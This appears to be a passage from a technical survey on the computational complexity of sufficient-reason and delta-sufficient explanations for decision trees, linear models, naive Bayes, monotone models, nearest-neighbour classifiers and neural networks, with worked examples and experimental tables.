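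The earlier proof hides a hard formula inside the model, which does not work for decision trees because it is easy to tell whether a tree ever outputs 1. Kozachinskiy instead uses random features to select one clause from a long list, and the tree then tests only that clause's variables. In the source problem, a clause is satisfied when exactly one of its variables is 1. This corresponds to leaving exactly one of the clause's variables free in the tree, which makes the output 1 with probability 3/4 instead of at most 5/8.

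The difference between satisfiable and unsatisfiable lists is small when averaged over all clauses. The final tree widens it by running many independent copies of the test in sequence and outputting 1 if enough copies output 1. The repetition makes the tree quasi-polynomially large, which is why the theorem needs the stronger assumption.

Counting completions is easy for decision trees, so their hardness comes entirely from choosing the set.

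### When fixing more features lowers the probability

The deletion algorithm depends on monotonicity, which δ-sufficient reasons can lack. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate why with an image of a cat and a dog that a network classifies as "cat". If an explanation contains the cat, adding the dog's pixels makes the prediction "cat" less likely.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with a function f that outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three features are 1. The example uses the input (1,1,1), where f outputs 1.

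| Number of features fixed at 1 | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5/8 |

With δ = 0.6, the deletion algorithm starts from all three features. Removing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps all three and stops. The result is a valid δ-sufficient reason, but no features were needed, because the empty set reaches 5/8 and is also δ-sufficient. Keeping every feature whose removal fails the check is safe for exact reasons but not here, because a smaller set can pass the check even when a larger set containing it fails.

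The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees when δ is part of the input, whereas n quick checks were enough for exact reasons. The proof uses trees that pick a clause at random and output 1 if it is satisfied, so the probability of output 1 equals the expected fraction of satisfied clauses. Deciding whether some group of fixed variables can be freed without lowering that fraction is NP-hard, even with two variables per clause. The paper also proves that finding smallest δ-sufficient reasons is hard for every fixed δ, but it leaves open whether finding subset-minimal ones is hard for a single fixed δ, such as 0.95.

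*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* also identifies trees for which the problem is easy. An algorithm that works upwards from the leaves can find even the smallest δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time, provided that the number of features any subtree shares with the rest of the tree stays below a fixed constant.

Deletion also works for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If the output is 1, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of keeping that output, and fixing a feature at 0 never raises it. Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal reason, although not necessarily a smallest one.

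For other trees, the paper translates the search into a SAT problem. The number of completions that reach each leaf is zero or a power of two, so the encoding adds these numbers in binary and compares the total with the threshold. The paper reports that solvers can handle practical instances.

### Guarantees that do exist

The hardness results concern the smallest reason for a particular input, in the worst case. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, relax both conditions and get a positive result for any model with yes/no features. For a random input, their algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − η in finding an explanation with an error of at most ε and a size polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/η, where C is the average size of a smallest exact reason over all inputs. The number of features affects the running time but not this bound on the size.

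The algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates the model. The full tree would usually be far too large to build, but explaining x requires only the path that x follows through it. At each step, the algorithm uses sampling to estimate which feature, once known, would make the output most stable under random noise. It adds that feature to the explanation and fixes it at its value in x before continuing. At the end, it checks the explanation by sampling and returns nothing if the error is too high. The size guarantee comes from a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which implies that a function with short reasons on average has a shallow decision tree that agrees with it on most inputs.

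Blanc and colleagues compare this with Anchor, which adds whichever feature most increases the estimated precision. If the output is the parity of two features among many, knowing any single feature leaves the probability of each output at 1/2. Unlike the noise-based score, estimated precision then doesn't distinguish the two relevant features from the others, so Anchor may add all of the irrelevant ones first.

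The guarantee is very weak in practice. Multiplying out the bounds in the proof gives an upper bound on explanation size of roughly C^6 / (ε^30 η^27), ignoring constants. For ε = η = 0.1, that is 10^57 times C^6, so the theorem limits explanation size only for models with more features than that. The algorithm may do far better than this bound.

A more basic limitation is that "most inputs" means most inputs under the uniform distribution. Nearly all 784-pixel black-and-white images look like static, so the algorithm could fail on every recognisable digit and the theorem would still hold. Blanc and colleagues name the uniform distribution and the restriction to yes/no features as the main limitations of their work.

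Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for every input to a linear model under the uniform distribution, the best set of k features is the k with the highest scores. A feature's score is the size of its weight, made negative if the feature's value opposes the decision. Choosing the features is therefore easy, even though computing the exact probability is #P-hard for these models.

They illustrate this with the weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the input (1,0,0,1,1), whose weighted sum is 6. The features' scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. With no features fixed, the probability of reaching the threshold is 1/4. Fixing features 1, 3 and 4 in turn raises it to 1/2, 7/8 and 1, so the smallest reason for δ = 0.8 is {1,3}.

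In larger models, the algorithm estimates these probabilities by sampling and uses binary search to find where they reach δ. Sampling error could still lead to a wrong result when a probability is very close to δ, so the algorithm first replaces δ with a random value δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to be very close to any of the probabilities that matter. With high probability, it then returns a smallest reason for δ*. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can set the target slightly above δ, while a customer who wants a short explanation can set it slightly below.

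The method runs in polynomial time but is still slow. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that it already takes a lot of computation for 500 features, with ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. For these values, their formula gives more than 100 million samples at each step of the search.

They also prove that a small change in δ can multiply the size of the smallest reason by nearly √d, so a smallest reason for δ* can be much larger or smaller than one for δ. In the example with 1,000 features, raising the required probability from 99.9999% to 100% increases the size of the smallest reason from 1 feature to 251.

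*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) replaces the set of features with a weighted sum of at most k features that equals the model's output at x. In one example, a model charges a borrower 8% interest, and the explanation is that a short credit history adds 11 points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3. A set of features could not show that one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

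For yes/no decisions, they measure an explanation by its relevance error, the probability that the model's decision changes on a random input with the same weighted sum as x. Minimising this error for neural networks is NP^PP-hard, so they minimise a quantity that is easier to estimate, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over random inputs, divided by four. They call this the fidelity error, and prove that

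relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error.

The parameter σ controls how close the random inputs are to x. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). This probability is 50% at σ = 0, which gives the uniform distribution, and about 95% at σ = 3. For explanations with five features, the factor in the bound is 32 at σ = 0 and 1.3 at σ = 3. Unlike the guarantee of Blanc and colleagues, this bound holds for every input x.

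The bound guarantees that an explanation with a low fidelity error also has a low relevance error. However, an explanation with a low relevance error can have a high fidelity error, and the method may overlook it. In theory, the method also needs about 2.9 million samples for five features out of 100 and an accuracy of 0.1, although Koriche and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. In their experiments, the explanations consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME's.

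### The answer depends on how the free features are filled in

The probability in the definition depends on the distribution of the free features as well as on the model. For the function f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) at the input (1,1,0), fixing nothing keeps the output at 1 with probability 5/8 under the uniform distribution. If each feature instead keeps its original value with probability 95%, the output stays at 1 more than 99% of the time. The empty set is then a 99%-sufficient reason, because the random inputs rarely differ from the one being explained. Choosing a small ε for exact explanations had a similar effect.

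A realistic distribution excludes cases that don't matter in practice, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of work experience, but Wäldchen and colleagues argue that it can also hide a model's mistakes. In their example, a classifier meant to recognise boats actually detects water. If the distribution contains only pictures of boats on water, every completion that keeps the boat's pixels fixed also includes water. The prediction stays the same, so the boat looks like a good explanation.

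Suppose a model has one feature for "boat" and one for "water" and outputs the value of the "water" feature, and that 99% of the boats in the data are on water.

| Fixed feature | Uniform distribution | Realistic distribution |
|---|---|---|
| boat | 50% | 99% |
| water | 100% | 100% |

For δ = 0.95, either feature alone is a δ-sufficient reason under the realistic distribution, so a developer could truthfully report "boat". Under the uniform distribution, only "water" is δ-sufficient, which exposes the fault.

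The uniform distribution has the opposite weakness. For images, it fills the free pixels with static, so the probability mostly measures how the network responds to static. A network that labels nearly all static "frog" would have very short explanations for "frog" and long ones for other labels.

The choice also affects which theorems apply. The proof that the highest-scoring features are best for linear models requires every feature to be 1 with the same probability. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists when these probabilities differ, even if the features are independent. But they show that for linear models with independent features, a δ-sufficient reason from which no single feature can be removed is always subset-minimal, so the problem in the three-feature example cannot occur. The next section covers global δ-sufficient reasons, which have to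 hold on average over many inputs and are easier to handle in some cases.

Even drawing the samples becomes difficult when features are correlated. A realistic completion has to fit the fixed features, so someone who holds part of a photograph fixed needs a second model to generate plausible versions of the rest. The 18,445 samples then estimate a probability under that generator, and the estimate does not account for the generator's errors.

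## Models and questions that can be handled in polynomial time

The hardness results so far concern particular questions about broad classes of models, such as all ReLU networks. The same question can be easy for a narrower class, and other questions can be easy even for a large network.

### Perceptrons and naive Bayes

Suppose a perceptron has four binary features with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and outputs 1 if the weights of the features equal to 1 add up to at least 6. On the input (1,1,1,1) the total is 10, so the output is 1. If we fix some of the features at 1, the total is lowest when all the others are 0. The fixed features are therefore sufficient exactly when their weights add up to at least 6.

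To find a smallest reason, we add features from heaviest to lightest until their weights total at least 6. Feature 1 has weight 4, and adding feature 2 brings the total to 7. So {1,2} is sufficient, and it is a smallest reason because no single feature reaches 6. The deletion algorithm can return a larger reason. If it tries the heaviest feature first, it deletes feature 1, because the remaining weights add up to exactly 6. It must then keep all the other features, so it returns {2,3,4}, which is subset-minimal but has three features.

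*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves that taking the heaviest features first always gives a smallest reason. If a smallest reason leaves out the heaviest feature, swapping one of its features for the heaviest cannot lower the total, so the new set is also sufficient and has the same size. Repeating the swap with the next heaviest features turns any smallest reason with k features into the k heaviest ones. The problem resembles the NP-hard knapsack problem, except that all items have the same size, because each feature adds one to the size of the explanation.

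If weights can be negative or features can take many values, we rank features by how much the total could fall if each one changed. The same method works for naive Bayes classifiers. They multiply the prior odds of a class by one factor per feature, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

In one example, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young from their opinion of four stations. The odds start at 1 to 9. This listener likes station 1, which multiplies the odds by 32, and dislikes station 2, which multiplies them by 19. Liking station 3 multiplies them by 0.06, and disliking station 4 multiplies them by 3.2. The final odds are about 12.6 to 1, so the model answers "young". The opinions of stations 1 and 2 have the largest potential effect, and together they are sufficient for this answer because the odds are still 1.05 to 1 in the worst case, where the listener likes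 both of the other stations. The guarantee therefore includes listeners to whom the model assigns only a 51% probability of being young.

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the method on naive Bayes models for 37 datasets. Finding a reason never took more than a few tens of microseconds, whereas Anchor took 1.55 seconds on average and SHAP about 100 seconds. The method can also list all the subset-minimal reasons with only a short delay between one and the next. Each decision had about 29,000 of them on average, even with the program stopping at a million.

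Other questions about perceptrons remain hard. Barceló and colleagues showed that counting completions is #P-complete. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) lists another hard question, whether a given feature appears in any subset-minimal reason. In the example with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last feature appears in one because 3 and 2 add up to 5, so its weight of 1 makes the difference. If the weights were 4, 2, 2 and 1, the first three could produce only even totals, and the last feature would never matter. Deciding whether a feature can matter is again the NP-complete problem of making some numbers add up to a given total, so deciding whether it never matters is coNP-complete.

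The ranking method works for any model that adds up one term per feature. In a neural additive model, each term is the output of a small network, so we first need the lowest output of each network over the range of its feature. Finding this minimum is a verification problem with a single input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses this structure to find both smallest and subset-minimal explanations.

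### Decision trees

For decision trees, deletion quickly finds a subset-minimal reason, but finding a smallest one is NP-complete. Contrastive reasons are easier, and *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) proves that computing all the subset-minimal ones takes polynomial time. Any change that flips the output must lead to a leaf with the other label, and the features that must change are those where the input disagrees with the path to that leaf. A tree with 500 leaves therefore has fewer than 500 subset-minimal contrastive reasons for any input. In the four-feature tree built from a dominating set problem, the subset-minimal contrastive reasons for the input (1,1,1,1) are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}.

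Using this list to find a smallest sufficient reason is still hard, as it was for small ensembles. But the features in the list are the same ones that appear in some subset-minimal sufficient reason, so identifying them is easy for trees, although it is hard for perceptrons.

Bassan, Amir and Katz describe the problem as hard for decision trees too, but their result is for free decision diagrams. Unlike in a tree, branches in a diagram can merge, so a small diagram can contain exponentially many paths, too many to list.

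### Monotone models

A model is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the output. A lender might require this so that a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) finds a subset-minimal reason for any monotone model by running the model twice per feature. To check whether a set of fixed features is sufficient, it runs the model with all the free features at their lowest values, then with all of them at their highest. Every other completion lies between these two, so if both get the same class, all completions do.

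They illustrate this with a model that grades students. The score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project, and gets an A. The algorithm goes through the features in order:

| Feature tried | Lowest score if it is free | Lowest grade | Result |
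|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | 6.5 | C | keep |
| exam | 3.5 | E | keep |
| homework | 9 | A | leave free |
| project | 9 | A | leave free |

The highest grade is an A in every row, so each case depends only on the lowest grade. The quiz and exam marks are a subset-minimal reason for the A.

In a test on bankruptcy data, the method needed 24 runs of the model per decision, compared with 1,217 for Anchor. Anchor's explanations had counterexamples for 64% of the decisions on the bankruptcy data and 19% on a medical dataset. The exact reasons averaged 2.0 features on the bankruptcy data, compared with 2.2 for Anchor, and both methods averaged about 1.3 on the medical data.

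An auditor who can run a large network but not inspect its internals could still use this approach. But the auditor has to know that the network is monotone, and running it on a sample of inputs cannot prove that. The developer can guarantee monotonicity by design, for example by using a ReLU network with no negative weights. In another test, Marques-Silva and colleagues used a tool that wraps a trained network to make it monotone. Finding all the explanations for one decision then took 106 seconds on average, almost all of it spent running the wrapped network.

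*Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) shows that monotonicity alone does not make smallest explanations tractable. An OR of ANDs without negations, such as (a AND b) OR (c AND d), is monotone, and a ReLU network can compute it, but finding a smallest reason when such a formula outputs 0 is already NP-hard. Monotonicity makes it easy to check a candidate reason, which only lowers the difficulty from Σ2P-complete to NP-complete.

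Listing reasons is also hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that for a monotone model with N features, it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision has more than N/2 subset-minimal reasons.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest ones, where k is odd. If each neighbour is an image with 784 pixels, displaying the neighbours does not show which pixels mattered, although people often consider the model interpretable because it can display them. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies sufficient reasons for these models and reports that the computational difficulty depends on how the model measures distance.

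| Distance | k | Checking a set | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any fixed value | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| sum of differences, or number of differing yes/no features | 1 | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| sum of differences | fixed, 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| number of differing yes/no features | fixed, 3 or more | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete |

Wherever checking takes polynomial time, deletion also finds a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time.

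With Euclidean distance, the points closer to one example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that get a particular label therefore form regions with flat sides, and linear programming can determine whether any completion falls inside one. There are up to m^(2k) regions for m examples, so 1,000 examples can produce up to a million regions for k = 1 and up to 10^30 for k = 5.

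The other two distances do not produce flat boundaries, but the k = 1 case is still easy. To check whether some completion can be closest to a particular example with the other label, we copy that example's values into the free features. No other completion gives that example a greater advantage over competing examples, so one test per example is enough. For k = 3, the input has to be close to two such examples at once. These may differ on the free features, and choosing which one to copy for each feature is a hard combinatorial problem.

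Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for k = 1, because a fast method would also solve the vertex cover problem quickly. The proof treats each vertex of a graph as a feature. For every edge, the training set contains a negative example with 1s at both ends of the edge and two positive examples with a 1 at only one end. The all-zeros input is closer to the positive examples, so it is classified as positive. If a set of vertices contains at least one end of every edge, fixing those features at 0 keeps some positive example closer than every negative one. If the set misses an edge, setting both ends of that edge to 1 produces a stored negative example.

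Solvers still handled some of the NP-hard problems well. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues computed explanations for k = 1 in under two minutes, with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

### Compiling a model into another form

If a model's structure doesn't make these questions easy, one can try translating the model into a form that does, as Shih and colleagues did with decision diagrams. Any guarantee about the diagram also holds for the model, because both compute the same function. On a free diagram, checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason takes polynomial time in the diagram's size, but finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard.

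Whether the diagram becomes exponentially large can depend on the order in which it tests the features. Take the formula

(x1 AND y1) OR (x2 AND y2) OR ... OR (xn AND yn),

and a diagram in which every path tests the features in the same order. If each x comes just before its partner y, the diagram needs only 2n + 2 nodes. If all the x's come before all the y's, it needs a separate branch for each combination of x's, and has 2^(n+1) nodes. For 20 pairs, that is 42 nodes in the first order and more than two million in the second. Some functions have no good order. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers, the diagram grows exponentially whatever the order.

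Marques-Silva and colleagues (2020) also tried compiling their naive Bayes models, after converting all features to yes/no. The compiler succeeded on only 9 of the 37 models within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. Compiling those nine took from one second to more than an hour, and listing all the reasons afterwards was quick. Their direct method needed no compilation, so compiling naive Bayes models has little benefit.

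If a model is monotone and has a small diagram, a smallest sufficient reason for a positive decision can be found in polynomial time. Shih and colleagues define a minimum-cardinality explanation of a positive decision, which keeps as few of the input's 1s as possible, sets the rest to 0, and still gets the same output. In their admissions example, an applicant with all four qualifications would still be admitted with only work experience and good grades. For a monotone model, setting the omitted features to 0 is the worst case, so the remaining 1s are a smallest sufficient reason. Finding them is a shortest-path problem, where the shortest path is the one that reaches a positive leaf using the fewest 1s.

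### Reasons for a whole model

The reasons discussed so far each explain one decision, while a global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient for every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that a model has only one subset-minimal global reason, which consists of every feature that can ever affect the output. The set must include any feature that can flip the output for even one input. The remaining features aren't needed because we can change any number of them, one at a time, without changing the output.

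For f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), the global reason contains all three features. For an image classifier, it could easily contain every pixel. Exact global reasons are therefore more useful for finding features that a model ignores than for producing short explanations. A lender could use one to prove that a model never relies on an applicant's sex, although the model might still rely on features that correlate with sex.

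There is only one candidate for the smallest global reason, which makes it easier to find than the smallest local reason for decision trees and neural networks. For decision trees, finding the smallest global reason takes polynomial time, while the local problem is NP-complete. For neural networks, the global problem is coNP-complete and the local one is Σ2P-complete. A verifier can check each feature by looking for two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs, so 784 features need 784 queries. For perceptrons, the smallest local reason is easy to find but the global problem is coNP-complete, because we again have to work out which totals the other weights can produce to tell whether a feature ever matters.

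Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro use the same name for a different kind of explanation in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*. Their explanation is a condition that guarantees a particular class for every input that meets it, and the condition can compare features with each other. For example, a bank's model might approve anyone who has stable employment and whose answers on "existing debt" and "good credit history" are the same. The condition does not have to mention every feature that matters.

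Checking these conditions is easy for perceptrons. For free decision diagrams it is coNP-complete, even though checking an ordinary set of features is easy. The proof gives each occurrence of a variable in a logic formula its own feature, and a small diagram can compute the resulting function. The condition then requires all copies of each variable to be equal, which restores the original formula and its difficulty.

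### Averaging over inputs

Bassan and colleagues (2026) relax the global definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For each input x, they take the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values from x, and then average this probability over all inputs:

v(S) = E over random x [ Pr over random z ( f(z) = f(x), given z_S = x_S ) ].

S is a global δ-sufficient reason if v(S) is at least δ. For a single input, fixing more features can lower the probability. Bassan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to the average. The earlier function that outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three features are 1 shows the difference:

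| Features fixed | Probability for the input (1,1,1) | Average over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18/32 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 20/32 |
| 3 | 1 | 32/32 |

Inputs with the same values on S form a group. If a share p of a group gets output 1, two random members of the group get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits each group in two. Because p² + (1 − p)² is convex, a split can never lower the average probability, although it can lower the probability for one of the groups. With nothing fixed, p is 5/8 and the probability is 17/32. Fixing feature 1 splits the inputs into two groups with p = 1/2 and p = 3/4. The probabilities for these groups are 1/2 and 5/8, which average 18/32. The input (1,1,1) is in the first group, so its probability falls from 17/32 to 1/2.

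Since the average is monotone, the deletion algorithm works again and returns a subset-minimal reason. For decision trees with independent features, computing the average takes polynomial time, so the algorithm does too. The local version is NP-hard. Subset-minimal global δ-sufficient reasons, unlike exact ones, need not be unique, and some functions have exponentially many.

For a neural network, the average over all inputs is hard to compute exactly, so Bassan and colleagues replace it with an average over a fixed dataset. For each row, we count how many of the rows that agree with it on S get the same output. With 10,000 rows, this takes at most 100 million comparisons for each set S. The network runs only once per row, so the method works for any model that is quick to evaluate.

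But the result then describes only the model's outputs on that dataset. If every applicant in the data has a different income, fixing income leaves only one row, so income alone is a 100%-sufficient global reason for any model. Grouping incomes into bands would help, but with enough features each applicant has a different combination of bands, and that combination is sufficient for the same reason.

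An average can also be high when results are poor for some people. A value of 95% is possible if the features determine the decision for 90% of applicants and are no better than a coin toss for the other 10%. A rejected applicant in the second group would learn very little from the global reason.

### Approximating the smallest global reason

In the table above, fixing the first feature adds 1/32 to the average, fixing the second adds 2/32 and fixing the third adds 12/32. Bassan and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, a feature never adds less when more of the others are already fixed. This property is called supermodularity.

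For contrastive reasons, the corresponding value is the average probability that the output changes when the features in S are free and the others are fixed. In the same example, freeing one feature gives 12/32, freeing two gives 14/32 and freeing three gives 15/32. Each feature now adds less than the one before, a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns.

Because of diminishing returns, it is reasonable to build a set greedily, always adding the feature that raises the value most. If a small set of features reaches the target, at least one of them must close a good share of the remaining gap by itself, so the greedy choice closes at least as much. A 1982 theorem of Laurence Wolsey implies that the resulting contrastive reason is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the natural logarithm of the dataset's size, which is about 9 for 10,000 rows.

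For sufficient reasons, the guarantee has an extra term that grows when features matter mainly in combination. The parity of two features among many is a bad case, as it was for Anchor, because fixing either feature alone does not raise the average.

The independence assumption also limits both guarantees. If it must hold exactly within the dataset, the data must contain every combination of feature values, which means at least 1,024 rows for ten yes/no features and 2^784 for a black-and-white image of 784 pixels. The natural logarithm of 2^784 is about 543, so the bound would hardly improve on including every pixel. The greedy method may still do well on ordinary data, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Deletion's guarantee of subset-minimality does not depend on independence.

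Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a local reason within a constant factor of the smallest, even when the dataset has only one row. Suppose that row is all zeros, the free features take their values from it, and we are explaining a network's decision on the all-ones input. Each set S of fixed features then produces a different input, with 1s on S and 0s elsewhere, so finding a small S that keeps the output unchanged can require searching through every possible input.

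The two methods are not entirely comparable, because filling in values creates inputs that are not in the dataset, while the global method above only compares existing rows. If the global method also filled in values, monotonicity could fail. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its two features are equal and 0 otherwise, and the dataset has the rows (0,0) and (1,1). With no features fixed, replacing one row with another always gives output 1. With one feature fixed, half of the combinations mix the two rows and give output 0. The global problem is therefore easier partly because it only uses the model's outputs on existing rows.

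### Explaining a large network through a simpler model

These results suggest that one could train a small decision tree to imitate a large network and compute exact reasons for the tree instead. The guarantee applies to the tree, and how much it implies about the network depends on how closely the two agree.

Suppose the features are yes/no, and the tree disagrees with the network on 1% of all possible inputs. A sufficient reason for the tree with three features covers one eighth of the inputs. Even if every disagreement falls within that eighth, the two models disagree on at most 8% of the covered inputs. As long as they agree on the input being explained, the three features are at least a 92%-sufficient reason for the network. A reason with seven features covers 1/128 of the inputs, or about 0.8%, so the network could disagree with the tree on every covered input except the one being explained.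 Each extra feature doubles the possible error, so this argument is useful only for very short reasons. It also requires the disagreement rate over all possible inputs, but developers usually measure that rate on test data.

An exact guarantee requires a proof that the tree and the network agree on every completion of the chosen features. The tree has the same output on all of those completions, so this is the same as proving that the features are sufficient for the network, and the tree saves no work. Proving agreement on all inputs is also hard, even for the simplest possible surrogate, a model that always outputs 1, because Calautti and colleagues show that deciding whether a network always outputs 1 is coNP-complete.

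A surrogate can still help by supplying candidates. The tree quickly produces a short set of features, and a verifier or a sampling test then checks that set on the network itself. This takes one check instead of one for every feature. If the check succeeds, the guarantee applies to the network and doesn't depend on how well the tree imitates it. However, the set may not be minimal for the network, and if the check fails, the search has to continue.

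Compilation and the merged networks in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* avoid this problem, because their construction ensures that a proof of sufficiency also holds for the original model. Both methods need access to the network's internals, and neither has worked on a very large network.

A developer can also use the simple model to make the decisions. A lender whose model uses a dozen features might lose little accuracy by replacing a network with a decision tree, and every guarantee about the tree would then apply to the lender's actual decisions.

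## Training a network to output its own sufficient subsets

A developer can use a surrogate tree to select features for a verifier to check, or train the network itself to select them. The network then outputs, along with each prediction, a subset of features that should be sufficient for that prediction. This is called amortisation because the network learns to produce explanations once, during training, and each explanation then takes a single forward pass.

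Training a network to produce explanations saves time only if people need enough of them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a separate network to rank the parts of an image by importance, which takes about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. This saves time overall after roughly 1,000, 14,000 or 19,000 explanations, depending on which of three slower methods it replaces.

### Two outputs and two passes

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) applies the idea to sufficient reasons. Its network has two outputs that share hidden layers: the usual class prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the subset S.

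During training, each input goes through the network twice. The first pass produces the prediction and S. The second pass uses a masked input, which keeps the features in S and replaces all the others. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss is the standard penalty for predicting the wrong label. The faithfulness loss is high if the network assigns the masked input a different class from the original. The size loss is the sum of the scores. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, so S = {1,3} and the size loss is 1.8. If the network gives the original class a probability of 0.8 on the masked input, the faithfulness loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.2. If that probability is 0.1, the faithfulness loss is about 2.3.

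Without the size loss, the network could keep every feature and always be faithful. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ. When ξ was close to zero, the explanations stayed at about half the pixels, because the scores hardly moved from their random starting values. Bassan and colleagues think such a random half is probably enough to determine the prediction anyway. So the training can succeed by selecting better features or by changing the network until the selected features are enough, while a method that explains a finished network can only select better features.

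### Three ways to fill in the other features

The second pass needs values for the features outside S, and each way of choosing them corresponds to a different kind of sufficiency. *Baseline* masking uses fixed values, such as black pixels or the mask token that language models see during pre-training. *Probabilistic* masking draws them at random. *Robust* masking searches for the worst case within a small ball around the input, using a ten-step gradient-based adversarial attack.

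| Version | Finding a smallest subset | Checking one subset |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | NP-complete | one run of the network |
| probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | sampling, up to a small error |
| robust | Σ2P-complete | neural network verification |

The last two rows extend the earlier results for yes/no features to networks with continuous inputs. For the robust version, the proof adds ReLUs that force the original output whenever a feature has a value other than 0 or 1. Only inputs made of 0s and 1s can then be counterexamples, so the earlier proof still works.

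The baseline result is new. Given a formula φ, the proof builds a network that outputs 1 if φ is true or if all the features are 1. The input to explain is all 1s and the baseline is all 0s, so each set S corresponds to one assignment, as with the one-row dataset in the previous section. We can assume φ is false when all the features are 1, since otherwise we already know it is satisfiable. A sufficient set smaller than the whole input then exists exactly when φ is satisfiable. Baseline sufficiency is therefore hard only because there are so many subsets.

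The smallest subset is hard to approximate for the baseline version, as it is for the other two. Bassan and colleagues state that getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for n features, but their proof has a gap. It starts from the problem of finding a largest clique and uses the vertices outside the clique as the sufficient set. Those vertices form a vertex cover of the complement graph, and the smallest vertex cover is easy to approximate within a factor of 2. The result still holds because padding the "all 1s" condition with extra features works here as it did for δ-sufficient reasons. The smallest sufficient set then either has at most as many features as φ has variables, or is the entire input.

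### Results on images

Bassan and colleagues tested robust masking on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared it with Anchor, SIS and a gradient-based search, which they applied to normally trained networks. The attack could change only the pixels outside the explanation, by up to 0.12, and an explanation counted as faithful if the prediction stayed the same. Each cell gives the average share of pixels kept, the share of faithful explanations, and the time per image.

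| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 9.0%, 97.5%, 0.1 s | 20.9%, 86.5%, 0.8 s | 20.3%, 88.9%, 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1%, 4.3 s | 0.9%, 84.6%, 195 s | 0.2%, 77.3%, 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6%, 1.1 s | 60.7%, 92.4%, 15 s | 79.0%, 90.9%, 267 s |
| Trained output | 1.4%, 99.3%, 10^−6 s | 13.0%, 90.4%, 10^−5 s | 0.5%, 80.9%, 10^−4 s |

The trained networks produce explanations far faster on every dataset, but these explanations are both the smallest and the most faithful only on MNIST. On ImageNet, almost one explanation in five failed. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

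Training the ImageNet network took about 80 hours, compared with 21 for the standard one. At the speeds in the table, the network saves enough time to make up for the extra 59 hours after explaining about 800 images if the alternative is SIS, or 1,800 if it is Anchor. On MNIST, where Anchor is quick, making up for the extra training time takes about 13,500 images. These figures count a single training run and leave out the search for good settings, which tried 42 combinations, compared with 6 for standard training.

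The faithfulness figures are upper bounds because they come from an attack rather than a proof. A stronger attack might find counterexamples that this one missed, and the network was trained against the same kind of attack that later tested it. Anchor's score shows how lenient the test is. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a verifier confirmed only 25% of Anchor's MNIST explanations for changes of up to 0.01, whereas 97.5% passed the test here with changes twelve times as large. The networks were different and the verifier may have failed to prove some true claims, but much of the gap probably comes from counting an explanation as faithful whenever the attack fails.

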